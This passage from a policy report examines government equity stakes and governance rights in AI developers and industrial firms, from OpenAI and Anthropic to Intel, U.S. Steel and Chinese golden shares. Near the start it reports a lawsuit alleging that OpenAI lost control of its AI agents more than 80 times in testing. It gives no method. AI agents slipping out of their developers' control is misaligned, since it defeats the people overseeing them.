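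The agreement promises California Attorney General Bonta "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but it sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident. After the Hugging Face attack he opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, and on 16 November 2026 he sued the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and would keep working with his office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem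 every major AI laboratory had found.

Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use even against a company that had never signed an agreement with him. The memorandum apparently did not get him the incident records he wanted, and a federal shareholder with a similarly vague promise of information could have the same trouble. But the attorneys general have one advantage over a 5% shareholder, because new share issues cannot dilute their rights.

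Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not clarified whether the government's shares under the 5% proposal would be new ones or come from the Foundation. At OpenAI's March valuation, 5% of the company was worth $42.6 billion. Giving that amount from the Foundation's stake, which was worth close to $200 billion, would have used up about a fifth of it. The attorneys general could presumably challenge such a gift, because all of it would have come from a charity and OpenAI's other investors would have lost nothing.

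Other states and countries could not easily copy this arrangement at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. No charity controls these companies, so an attorney general has no charitable assets there to protect.

### Anthropic

The shares that Anthropic listed in November 2026 carry little power. The company has five classes of common stock, which it describes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the listing:

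- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds Class T. This class elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- The public can buy Class A, which carries one vote per share.
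- Strategic business partners are the main holders of Class N, which normally has no votes.
- Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters.

Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In a vote for the other three, the founders have 50.1% and all the Class A holders together have 49.9%, so a government with 5% of the Class A shares would cast about 2.5% of the vote. The founders could outvote it even if it bought every Class A share, and issuing more shares does not reduce their 50.1%. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven founders can presumably decide.

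When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which then gave outside investors a possible way around it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trust's majority on the board does not guarantee that it would object to a risky release.

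The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the four directors it elects could, as a majority of the board. A government might persuade the trust to elect its nominee as one of those directors. Getting an official appointed as a trustee would be harder, because trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested and a government shareholder would have money at stake.

The government would need a consent right to stop a release, and buying shares on the Nasdaq would not give it one. The board would have to grant the right by contract, or the founders would have to support a change to the charter. They may not be willing. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI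 safety after record IPO*. A government's request for a veto could look much like political pressure, even if the government wanted the same caution that Amodei promised.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold most of the shares that carry ten votes each. The public can buy shares with one vote or, in one class of Alphabet stock, no votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority at Alphabet.

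At either company, the founders' agreement would be worth more to a government than its own votes. Zuckerberg could elect a government nominee to Meta's board by himself, but he could also remove the nominee unless he had signed a contract not to. A consent right granted by the company would last longer and apply directly to model releases. Neither company is a public benefit corporation, so a director who wanted to delay a profitable model could not cite a public purpose in the charter, but could still argue that an accident would cost shareholders more than a delay. A court would probably accept that argument.

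A government can no longer take a stake in xAI alone. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. At that price, a 5% stake would have cost $88.5 billion and covered the rockets and satellites as well as the AI models. Musk controls the votes, and because SpaceX is a Texas corporation, its shareholders do not have the rights that Delaware law provides. A government would need a contract that named the AI business and still applied if Musk moved it to another of his companies.

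### Whether these structures hold under pressure

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors got the chief executive they wanted even though they had no votes over its board. The non-profit's board had six members, including Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four dismissed Altman without Brockman present and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. By the second day, according to Fan and Nguyen, the press was reporting that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. The employees' letter also demanded that the directors resign. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat when Altman returned.

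*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses this episode to argue that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong people. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how listed companies gradually give up their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable, for example by polluting more. Small shareholders sell even if they dislike pollution, because each knows that one person's decision will hardly affect the outcome. Directors expect this, so they adopt the profitable policy first to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the company by taking power from shareholders, for example with unequal voting shares or a board like a charity's.

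OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that, but they also paid their employees in shares and took investment from the technology companies that supplied their computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees had a great deal to lose in 2023. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of a planned purchase of their shares. A sale that went ahead in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had leverage beyond its job offers because it ran the servers, and Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them.

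The argument explains well why a board with full legal power gave way in five days, but it is less certain that the employees acted for money. The chapter states that it can only speculate, and many who signed the employees' letter may have sincerely believed its accusation that the directors were incompetent. The board had also dismissed a popular chief executive for a vague reason, rather than asking staff to accept a safety measure that would cost them money. Employees may also sometimes push for more caution. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control over AI.

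Since 2023 OpenAI has given its safety committee a formal approval right and written the mission-only rule for safety decisions into the company's charter. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. But the restructuring removed the old cap on investors' profits, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review from October 2026. This overlap is a weakness, because research on foundation-owned companies suggests they keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's management. The Foundation added its second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026.

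Hart and Zingales worried about hostile takeovers, but Anthropic's Class F share makes one almost impossible. The superstakeholders, however, have become stronger. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, employees now have a formal role in overruling the trust. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, each owned shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The Tech Portal also reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A long pause in releases would make those bills harder to pay, even if the trust supported the pause.

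The chapter proposes tying share awards to safety results, so that employees would lose money if the company had an accident. It concedes that someone would have to measure safety fairly, and that some harms might appear only years after the company had paid out the awards.

A government with a 5% stake would not have the leverage of the engineers or the cloud suppliers, but it might use a legal right that other shareholders would not. According to the chapter, Anthropic's lawyers said that the company, or shareholders who had owned enough of it for long enough, could sue the trustees for failing in their duties. Profit-seeking shareholders would probably never sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable, according to the chapter. A government that cared about safety might sue, if Anthropic has kept this right and the government's stake was large enough to qualify.

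## What governance rights has the United States taken with its recent shareholdings?

The American government's existing stakes are the best guide to the terms it might accept from an AI developer. Its largest holding, in the chipmaker Intel, gives it almost no formal power. Its single share in U.S. Steel carries a long list of vetoes. At the mining company MP Materials, most of its influence comes from contracts.

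### Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, to the Department of Commerce. In exchange the government would pay out $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the securities regulator. All of this money came from awards Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act. About $5.7 billion was left over from a grant for factories, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. The price was $20.47 a share, below the market price.

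In its press release, Intel called the US government's stake passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Three days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said of the plan, "It's not governance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025).

The shares carry votes, but Commerce must cast them for the board's nominees and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend, unless doing so would break the law. It may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the share agreement, make the agreement hard for Intel to keep, or "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the government. That last exception could be broad. If shareholders voted on a merger with a foreign chipmaker, for example, Commerce might argue that the merger would harm the relationship and vote against it.

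A promise to vote with the board makes it harder for a challenger to win a board seat. Suppose Intel had 1,000 shares, the government owned 99 of them, and every holder voted in a contest between the board's candidate and a challenger. The challenger would need 501 votes from the other 901 shares, or 55.6% of them. If the government's shares had no votes, the challenger would need only 451, or just over half. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who is suing over the deal, argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that the directors should have neutralised the government's votes but instead took them for themselves.

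The government also received a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, for 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Commerce can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel's board can still sell the foundry, but a sale could cost the other shareholders a lot. In late 2026 Intel's shares stood at $62.54, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*. At that price the government could buy shares worth $15 billion for $4.8 billion. If the price fell below $20, the warrant would no longer deter a sale.

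The government has less formal say over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had as a grant-maker. Under the 2024 grant agreement, Commerce paid Intel as it reached construction milestones and could withhold payments if a project missed its deadline. The August deal cancelled Intel's obligations under that agreement as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. In September, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Lutnick objecting that the money came without conditions or safeguards for workers and taxpayers.

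### U.S. Steel

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, President Trump could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds. He approved it on condition that the government received a golden share. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares, and the golden share pays no dividend, but U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to:

- reduce the investment that Nippon promised, about $11 billion by 2028
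- change the company's name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home out of the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- make a large acquisition of a competing American business
- close or idle its American plants, within set periods
- take certain decisions on trade, labour and buying materials from abroad.

The government may also appoint one independent director. While Trump is president, consent has to come from him or his designee, and after that from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter lists the decisions that need consent but sets no criteria for a president to grant or refuse it.

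The administration used this power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that the government would use the golden share to block it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, credit the administration with forcing the company to reopen the plant. The company announced in December that it would restart a blast furnace there, but gave customer demand as the reason.

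An AI developer's charter would need a different list, and the government would find it harder to police because an AI company can start using a new model internally without outsiders finding out, while a steel company's workers and town would notice if it closed a plant.

### MP Materials

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earth minerals in California and makes magnets from them. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) lists the other parts of the deal: a warrant, a $150 million loan, a ten-year price floor, and a long-term commitment to support purchases of magnets from a new factory. The preferred stock can convert into ordinary shares, and together with the warrant it could give the Pentagon about 15% of the company, enough to make it the largest shareholder. The announced terms did not include a board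 seat.

The price floor is $110 a kilogram for the company's main product, a compound of two rare earth metals. If the market price is $60, the government pays the company the $50 difference. A company that depends on one customer for this much of its income has reason to listen to that customer, regardless of who holds its voting shares. The Pentagon could have offered the price floor and the purchase commitment without buying any shares. A government could similarly put safety conditions in a contract to buy AI services, although those conditions would have less influence on a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere.

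### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The government owned far larger stakes after the financial crisis, and it said more publicly about how it would use them. When it rescued General Motors in 2009, it took 60.8% of the reorganised company's ordinary shares. The Obama administration published principles for its role as an owner. The government would not interfere in day-to-day management, and no government employee would sit on the board. The Treasury would vote only on core matters, such as the choice of directors and major transactions, and would sell its shares as soon as practical.

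These limits left the Treasury considerable influence at the start. It chose most of the new company's first directors, and the administration had already asked the previous chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. The principles did not bind Congress. In June 2009 Barney Frank, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called GM's chief executive about a parts warehouse in Frank's Massachusetts district that the company planned to close. GM agreed to keep it open for about another year.

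The Treasury held about a third of the shares in the bank Citigroup and agreed to mirror voting on most questions, which meant casting its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It could vote as it chose on directors and major transactions. Mirror voting would have made the Intel stake neutral. Suppose the owners of the other 901 shares in the earlier example favour the challenger by 480 to 421. With mirror voting, the government's 99 votes split about 53 to 46 and the challenger still wins. Under Intel's actual terms, all 99 go to the board's candidate, who wins by 520 to 480.

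The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used another method at the insurer AIG. In September 2008 it lent the company $85 billion and demanded a stake of just under 80% as part of the terms. The shares went into a trust, and three independent trustees voted them for the Treasury's benefit.

| Company | Stake | Votes | Board seats | Vetoes | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (2025) | 9.9%, plus a warrant | With the board, apart from listed exceptions | None | None | Share agreement |
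| U.S. Steel (2025) | One golden share | No ordinary votes | One independent director | Long list, including plant closures | Charter, but not the full security agreement |
| MP Materials (2025) | About 15%, counting the warrant | Preferred stock that can convert into ordinary shares | None announced | Influence mainly through contracts | Company filings |
| General Motors (2009) | 60.8% | Core matters only | Treasury chose most of the first directors, but no officials | None needed with a majority | Agreements and ownership principles |
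| AIG (2008) | Just under 80% | Cast by independent trustees | None for officials | Conditions in the loan | Loan and trust agreements |

### A portfolio without a manager

By late October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Mint republished. The Cato Institute counted 41 businesses. The Council on Foreign Relations put total spending at about $30 billion. Of the 43 deals, 14 were in semiconductors and at least 16 were in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Another nine were in quantum computing, and most of those nine had not yet closed.

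Different departments negotiated these deals, many of which mix shares with loans and supply agreements. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". He mainly wants someone to track and rebalance the portfolio, but the lack of a coordinator also affects how the government votes its shares. If one department held shares in OpenAI and another held shares in Anthropic, nobody would be responsible for deciding whether the two departments should press for the same safety rules, or what to do if a rule helped one company at the other's expense.

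The portfolio may grow quickly. In 2026, the Defense Department set up a unit to find and carry out deals worth up to $200 billion, according to *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Council on Foreign Relations opinion piece by a former Pentagon official.

### How the government obtained the Intel shares

The administration had leverage over Intel before it asked for shares, because it was withholding the company's grant money. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion for its factories. According to Paisner, it had earned and claimed another $850 million but had not been paid. On 7 August Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Four days later Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Trump later said he had suggested at the meeting that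 the United States should have 10% of Intel, and that Tan had replied he would consider it. Tan did not mention a stake in the letter he sent to his board afterwards.

Court documents that became public in November 2026 describe the following days. WIRED obtained them, and Attack of the Fanboy summarised its report. On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's chief financial officer. According to Intel's notes of the call, he warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce a deal on the proposed terms that Friday. Shapiro conceded that the board could refuse, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also said the directors should think about the benefits of having a friend in the administration, which could help Intel with customers, among other things.

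According to the minutes of a later board meeting, the directors disliked the financial terms offered at that point. They still voted for a deal that Friday.

These documents strongly support the claim that Commerce threatened Intel, because the company's own people wrote them at the time, before anyone had sued. Paisner also alleges that the directors feared for their own reputations after Trump attacked Tan, and that this fear tainted their judgement. A director might well have felt that way, but the passages quoted in the press do not show it. The directors also had an ordinary business reason to agree, since Intel had lost $19 billion in 2024 and needed cash, and the government was holding billions that it might never release.

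Intel disputes Paisner's account. In their motion to dismiss the suit, the company's lawyers argue that there was some negotiation, that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately, and that it aligned the government's interests with those of the shareholders. According to a Los Angeles Times column, Commerce asked in its term sheet of 20 August for warrants over a further 9.9% of the company, about twice what the signed deal contains. If so, the board got the warrant cut by about half in two days, which may support the lawyers' claim that there was negotiation, but the column may have the number wrong.

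Paisner brought a derivative suit, meaning he sues on Intel's behalf and any remedy goes to the company. He wants the court to declare the agreement void and cancel the government's shares. His case also shows how slowly a shareholder's inspection rights work. He asked for Intel's records in November 2025, and Intel at first refused. By the time he filed the suit on 5 March 2026, he had obtained internal documents, but the board minutes were blacked out in the public version of his complaint. The public learned what was in the minutes 15 months after the board met.

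Paisner filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery, but Commerce moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge was due to hear it on 10 December 2026, according to Stan's *'Rejection will have consequences'* (2026). Before the court considers the facts, Paisner must show that he is entitled to sue. A shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring the company's claim. Paisner did not, and he argues that asking would have been futile because most of the directors had approved the deal.

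If the plaintiff defeats the motion to dismiss, he will still have to prove coercion, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Intel also agreed to cover Commerce's legal costs from the deal, including future litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Skadden Steers Intel in Deal With Trump to Boost Chipmaker*. Intel's shareholders may therefore end up paying for both sides' defence.

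### Whether a passive stake stays passive

The Intel agreement does not give the government the control that Trump claimed on the day Intel announced the deal, when he wrote that the United States "now fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL". There is much less evidence that the government has influenced Intel since becoming a shareholder than that it pressured the company beforehand.

In August 2026, as he prepared to announce a $15 billion sale of new shares, Tan called Lutnick. The government decided not to buy any, which meant that its percentage would shrink, but Lutnick approved of the sale, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Nothing in Intel's description of the agreement required Tan to ask. Chief executives often consult their largest shareholder before a big share issue, and there is no sign that Lutnick changed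 the plan. It is unclear what would have happened if he had objected, but few chief executives would willingly defy a shareholder that also helps to run export controls, particularly if the president had recently tried to get them sacked.

In December 2025, Intel also made it easier for the administration to talk to the company by hiring Robin Colwell, the deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, to run its government affairs (Bloomberg Government, *Intel Enlists Trump Official to Oversee Government Affairs*, 2025). Large companies often hire former officials, so the hire is weak evidence about the effect of the shares.

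The government owns no stake in Nvidia, but in November 2026 Trump publicly urged its board to rehire Jensen Huang, whom it had forced out as chief executive less than two weeks before. The board took him back, and Trump congratulated it, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. The directors may have had their own reasons, but if a president can press a company he has no shares in over who should run it, it is hard to attribute the government's influence at Intel to its shares. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute sees the Intel deal itself as coercion, and worries that such companies will make decisions for political rather than commercial reasons.

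U.S. Steel is the clearest case of influence through a share, since Lutnick could threaten to use a veto that the government actually had.

A later government could also make the Intel stake less passive. Intel warned its investors that Commerce can amend the agreement on its own to comply with future changes in federal law. If Congress ordered departments to vote their shares independently, Commerce could presumably drop its promise to vote with the board. Intel added that it is "inherently uncertain" whether anyone can enforce an agreement against the government. The government also still has other powers over Intel. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) points out that the government is Intel's regulator, grant provider and defence customer as well as its shareholder. An AI developer that accepted a passive stake would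 be relying on officials in all those roles to keep one department's promise.

### Which laws allow these stakes?

Congress has explicitly authorized a few agencies to buy shares, including the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, and the Small Business Administration. The Commerce Department, which has no such explicit authority, relies on a clause in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into such "transactions as may be necessary". It argues that these can include payments in a form the Act does not specify. Other deals rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government support industries it needs for national defence.

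Commerce argues that Congress chose broad words and did not exclude shares. Paisner replies that Congress set up the CHIPS programme to provide grants and loan guarantees, and that nothing in the Act mentions ownership. His reading seems more natural, because Congress has said so plainly when it wanted an agency to hold shares. The Council on Foreign Relations piece adds that previous administrations used these laws only for subsidies, grants and loans, and that Congress was considering amending the Defense Production Act to formally allow equity stakes. Lawmakers would have less reason to add that power if that Act already clearly contained it. But courts sometimes interpret general words broadly, especially when national security is involved.

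The golden share in U.S. Steel has a firmer legal basis. The Defense Production Act lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and lets the government negotiate conditions for allowing one. These powers apply only when a foreign company wants to buy an American one, so the government could not currently use them to get a golden share in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Lawyers call the authority for the other stakes untested because no court has ruled on it, and few people can ask a court to do so. A company that has accepted a deal rarely wants to sue the government, and taxpayers usually cannot sue merely because they object to how public money is used. The company's other shareholders remain as possible challengers. Intel warned its shareholders that a court, Congress or the executive might later find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable".

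The Treasury had clearer instructions in 2008. The law Congress passed for the bank rescues expressly let the Treasury buy financial assets and required it to take warrants from the companies it helped. If a warrant covered voting shares in a listed bank, the Treasury had to agree not to vote them.

The closest precedent for the Intel suit came from the AIG stake, which the government did not take under that law. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, was run by AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg and sued the government in 2011 for at least $25 billion. In *Starr v. United States*, a trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had the power to lend to AIG but not to demand ownership in return. He awarded no damages because, without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have received nothing. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the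 ruling against the government. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had been allowed to take the shares. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

Paisner has avoided Starr's mistake by suing on Intel's behalf, but he still has to persuade the court to let him do so without the board's agreement. He may have a better case than Starr did on the question of loss. Intel was struggling in August 2025 but, as The D&O Diary notes, it was not facing insolvency, and it had already won the grants it received in exchange for its shares. The government can answer that the share price has more than doubled since the deal, so the other shareholders have also done well, but that would not settle whether Commerce had the legal power to take a tenth of the company.

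## What happened when other states held special rights in companies?

The Chinese state has gained board seats and vetoes at large internet companies by buying 1% of a subsidiary. European governments have relied on larger stakes, double voting rights and golden shares, and several of these governments lost their special rights in court.

### China's 1% stakes

Chinese regulators call their golden shares "special management shares". They wanted to let media companies raise private and foreign money while the state kept its influence over them, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* by Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking these shares to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, the Financial Times reported (republished in the NZ Herald). In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration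 of China, which regulates the internet, ordered all online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari.

The Chinese state usually buys shares in the subsidiary that holds a company's licences. Weibo, a social media company similar to X, is an example. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so foreign investors buy shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, which controls the Chinese businesses through contracts. One of those businesses, Weimeng, holds Weibo's main content licences. According to Weibo's annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*), four employees own 99% of Weimeng and have assigned their votes to the Weibo group. WangTouTongDa, a state-backed investor, owns the other 1%. It can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto some decisions about content and financing. The businesses that Weibo controls by contract brought in 85.9% of its revenue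 in 2025, so the state can veto some decisions in an important part of the company without owning any of the listed shares.

In April 2021 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary to a state investor, and a government official named Wu Shugang joined the subsidiary's board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that the subsidiary holds some of the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The state took no stake in TikTok itself, as City AM reported in *Beijing takes stakes in ByteDance and Weibo domestic entities*. In January 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, and the subsidiary appointed a new director. People familiar with that deal told the Financial Times that the regulator wanted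 tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, but they did not mention Alibaba's AI models.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in Weibo's parent and ByteDance had given the government a director, vetoes over important corporate decisions and a more direct say over content. Examples of the state using these powers are much harder to find. The companies do not publish their board votes, and the Financial Times found that the rights attached to many of the deals were unclear. The public evidence supports little more than the description in a student brief from GW Law, which calls the shares a means of control "or at least the option of it".

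The Chinese government could also control content before it owned any shares. In 2018, three years before the state bought its 1% stake in ByteDance, regulators made the company close a popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. A director can see plans earlier than a regulator and object before a product appears. But a company that outvoted the state's director would still have to deal with the regulator, so the share cannot be the only source of the director's influence. A director appointed by the US government would have less regulatory power behind them, because the US constitution limits the government's power over speech.

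### State stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 the Chinese state acquired voting rights in DeepSeek, an AI developer that publishes the weights of its models. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Every investor but one had to put its money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. The exception, a state-backed AI investment fund, invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reported that the other investors cannot sell for five years, but the fund can.

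The fund invested around $150 million, which would buy at most 0.3% of a company worth over $50 billion. Liang controlled about 84% of DeepSeek, according to CIW's newsletter analysis *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), so the fund cannot outvote him. A board seat or a veto would give the fund far more influence. CIW refers to a state "seat", but the other reports mention only votes, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify the terms. No report describes the fund using its votes.

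DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The investors included the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, which also put their money into a partnership without votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The Chinese state therefore has both kinds of stake in the same company, and the stakes without votes may well be larger.

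India has taken a more modest approach with Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that builds language models. The government was expected to receive 1% to 2% of the company in return for subsidised computing power, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake in AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reported that Sarvam had received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, or roughly $11 million, to use 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. The reports of the deal do not mention a board seat, a veto or voting terms. HCLTech, an Indian technology company, bought 10.46% of Sarvam in June 2026, according to Business Standard (2026), so the government's stake would be much smaller than HCLTech's.

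The Indian public got one thing it wanted from Sarvam without a shareholder vote. The entrepreneur Paras Chopra asked why a company using taxpayers' money was keeping its work closed when privately funded start-ups were releasing theirs, and after public pressure Sarvam promised to release its models under permissive licences.

### Renault

*The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, an article from the American free-market think tank R Street, uses Renault, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom to argue against government stakes in AI companies. All three cases involved political interference, but R Street gets some details wrong and blames shareholdings for things that had other causes.

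France owned 15% of the carmaker Renault in early 2015. Under the Florange law of 2014, shareholders in a French listed company got two votes for each share they had held for at least two years, unless two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting went against this. Renault's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share. Before the meeting, Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, had the state buy another 4.7% for up to €1.23 billion. On 30 April the board's proposal won 60.5% of the votes, short of the two-thirds it needed, so it failed.

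France had no golden share in Renault, although R Street calls this the "weaponization of golden shares". It used ordinary shares and a high voting threshold, and the double votes that R Street says helped it win did not apply until 2016. The state could not be sure of blocking the proposal with its 19.7% of the shares. Renault's partner Nissan owned 15% that carried no votes, so the state would have had about 23% of the votes if every other share had been voted. Low turnout, opposition from other shareholders, or both must also have helped block the proposal.

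Double votes can be valuable to a patient shareholder. Suppose a government has 50 of a company's 1,000 shares and is the only holder that qualifies for double votes. It then casts 100 of 1,050 votes, or 9.5% instead of 5%, without buying more shares.

Macron's victory in the vote worried Nissan, because Renault owned 43.4% of Nissan and a stronger French state might use Renault to control it. To save the alliance between the two companies, France agreed in December 2015 to cap its votes at 17.9% on most ordinary questions, though the cap could rise to 20% if turnout was unusually high. Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's management. France sold the extra shares in 2017 for about €1.2 billion, roughly what it had paid.

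The state also had influence over Renault beyond its double votes. In 2019 Fiat Chrysler proposed a merger with Renault. France, which again owned 15% and had representatives on the board, asked the directors to postpone their decision by a few days because it wanted Nissan's support. This request in effect stopped the merger, as Fiat Chrysler withdrew its offer and blamed political conditions in France. Fiat Chrysler later merged with Renault's rival PSA.

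### Airbus and Deutsche Telekom

In 2006 Airbus announced that its largest aircraft, the A380, would be about two years late, and estimated that the delay would cost €4.8 billion in operating profit by 2010. The immediate cause was that engineers in Germany and France used incompatible versions of the same design software, so the wiring did not fit. Politics also contributed, because governments wanted factories in their own countries, which made Airbus harder to run as one company. R Street goes further and calls the crisis a direct result of the political structure that the government owners had imposed.

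The argument about job cuts was more plainly political. French and German leaders negotiated over where the cuts would fall, and the plan of February 2007 removed 4,300 jobs in France and 3,700 in Germany. Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison", according to R Street. France owned 15% of the parent company, EADS (which R Street wrongly calls the "Eastern Air Defense Sector", an American military unit), while the German federal government owned no shares in its own name. The carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the main German stake. Germany's influence came from its factories, its aircraft orders and its close ties to Daimler.

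Germany had the same influence in 2012, when EADS tried to merge with the British defence company BAE Systems. The companies dropped the merger largely because Chancellor Angela Merkel opposed it, although the federal government again held no shares directly.

In 2013, France, Germany and Spain gave up their formal power over Airbus's choice of directors and general strategy. They kept about a quarter of the shares between them, along with consent rights over sensitive defence businesses. Airbus overtook Boeing in 2019 as the largest maker of passenger aircraft, helped by the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. Airbus's record since 2013 is hard to reconcile with R Street's claim that even minority government ownership reliably leads to decline, though it fits the narrower claim that governments do harm when they interfere in management.

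Deutsche Telekom, the former German telephone monopoly, is R Street's weakest example. The German government has kept a stake of about 30%, counting shares held by its development bank. R Street argues that this protection let the company keep profiting from its old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead. Germany did fall behind on fibre, which reached about 30% of German homes at the end of 2023, against 64% across the European Union.

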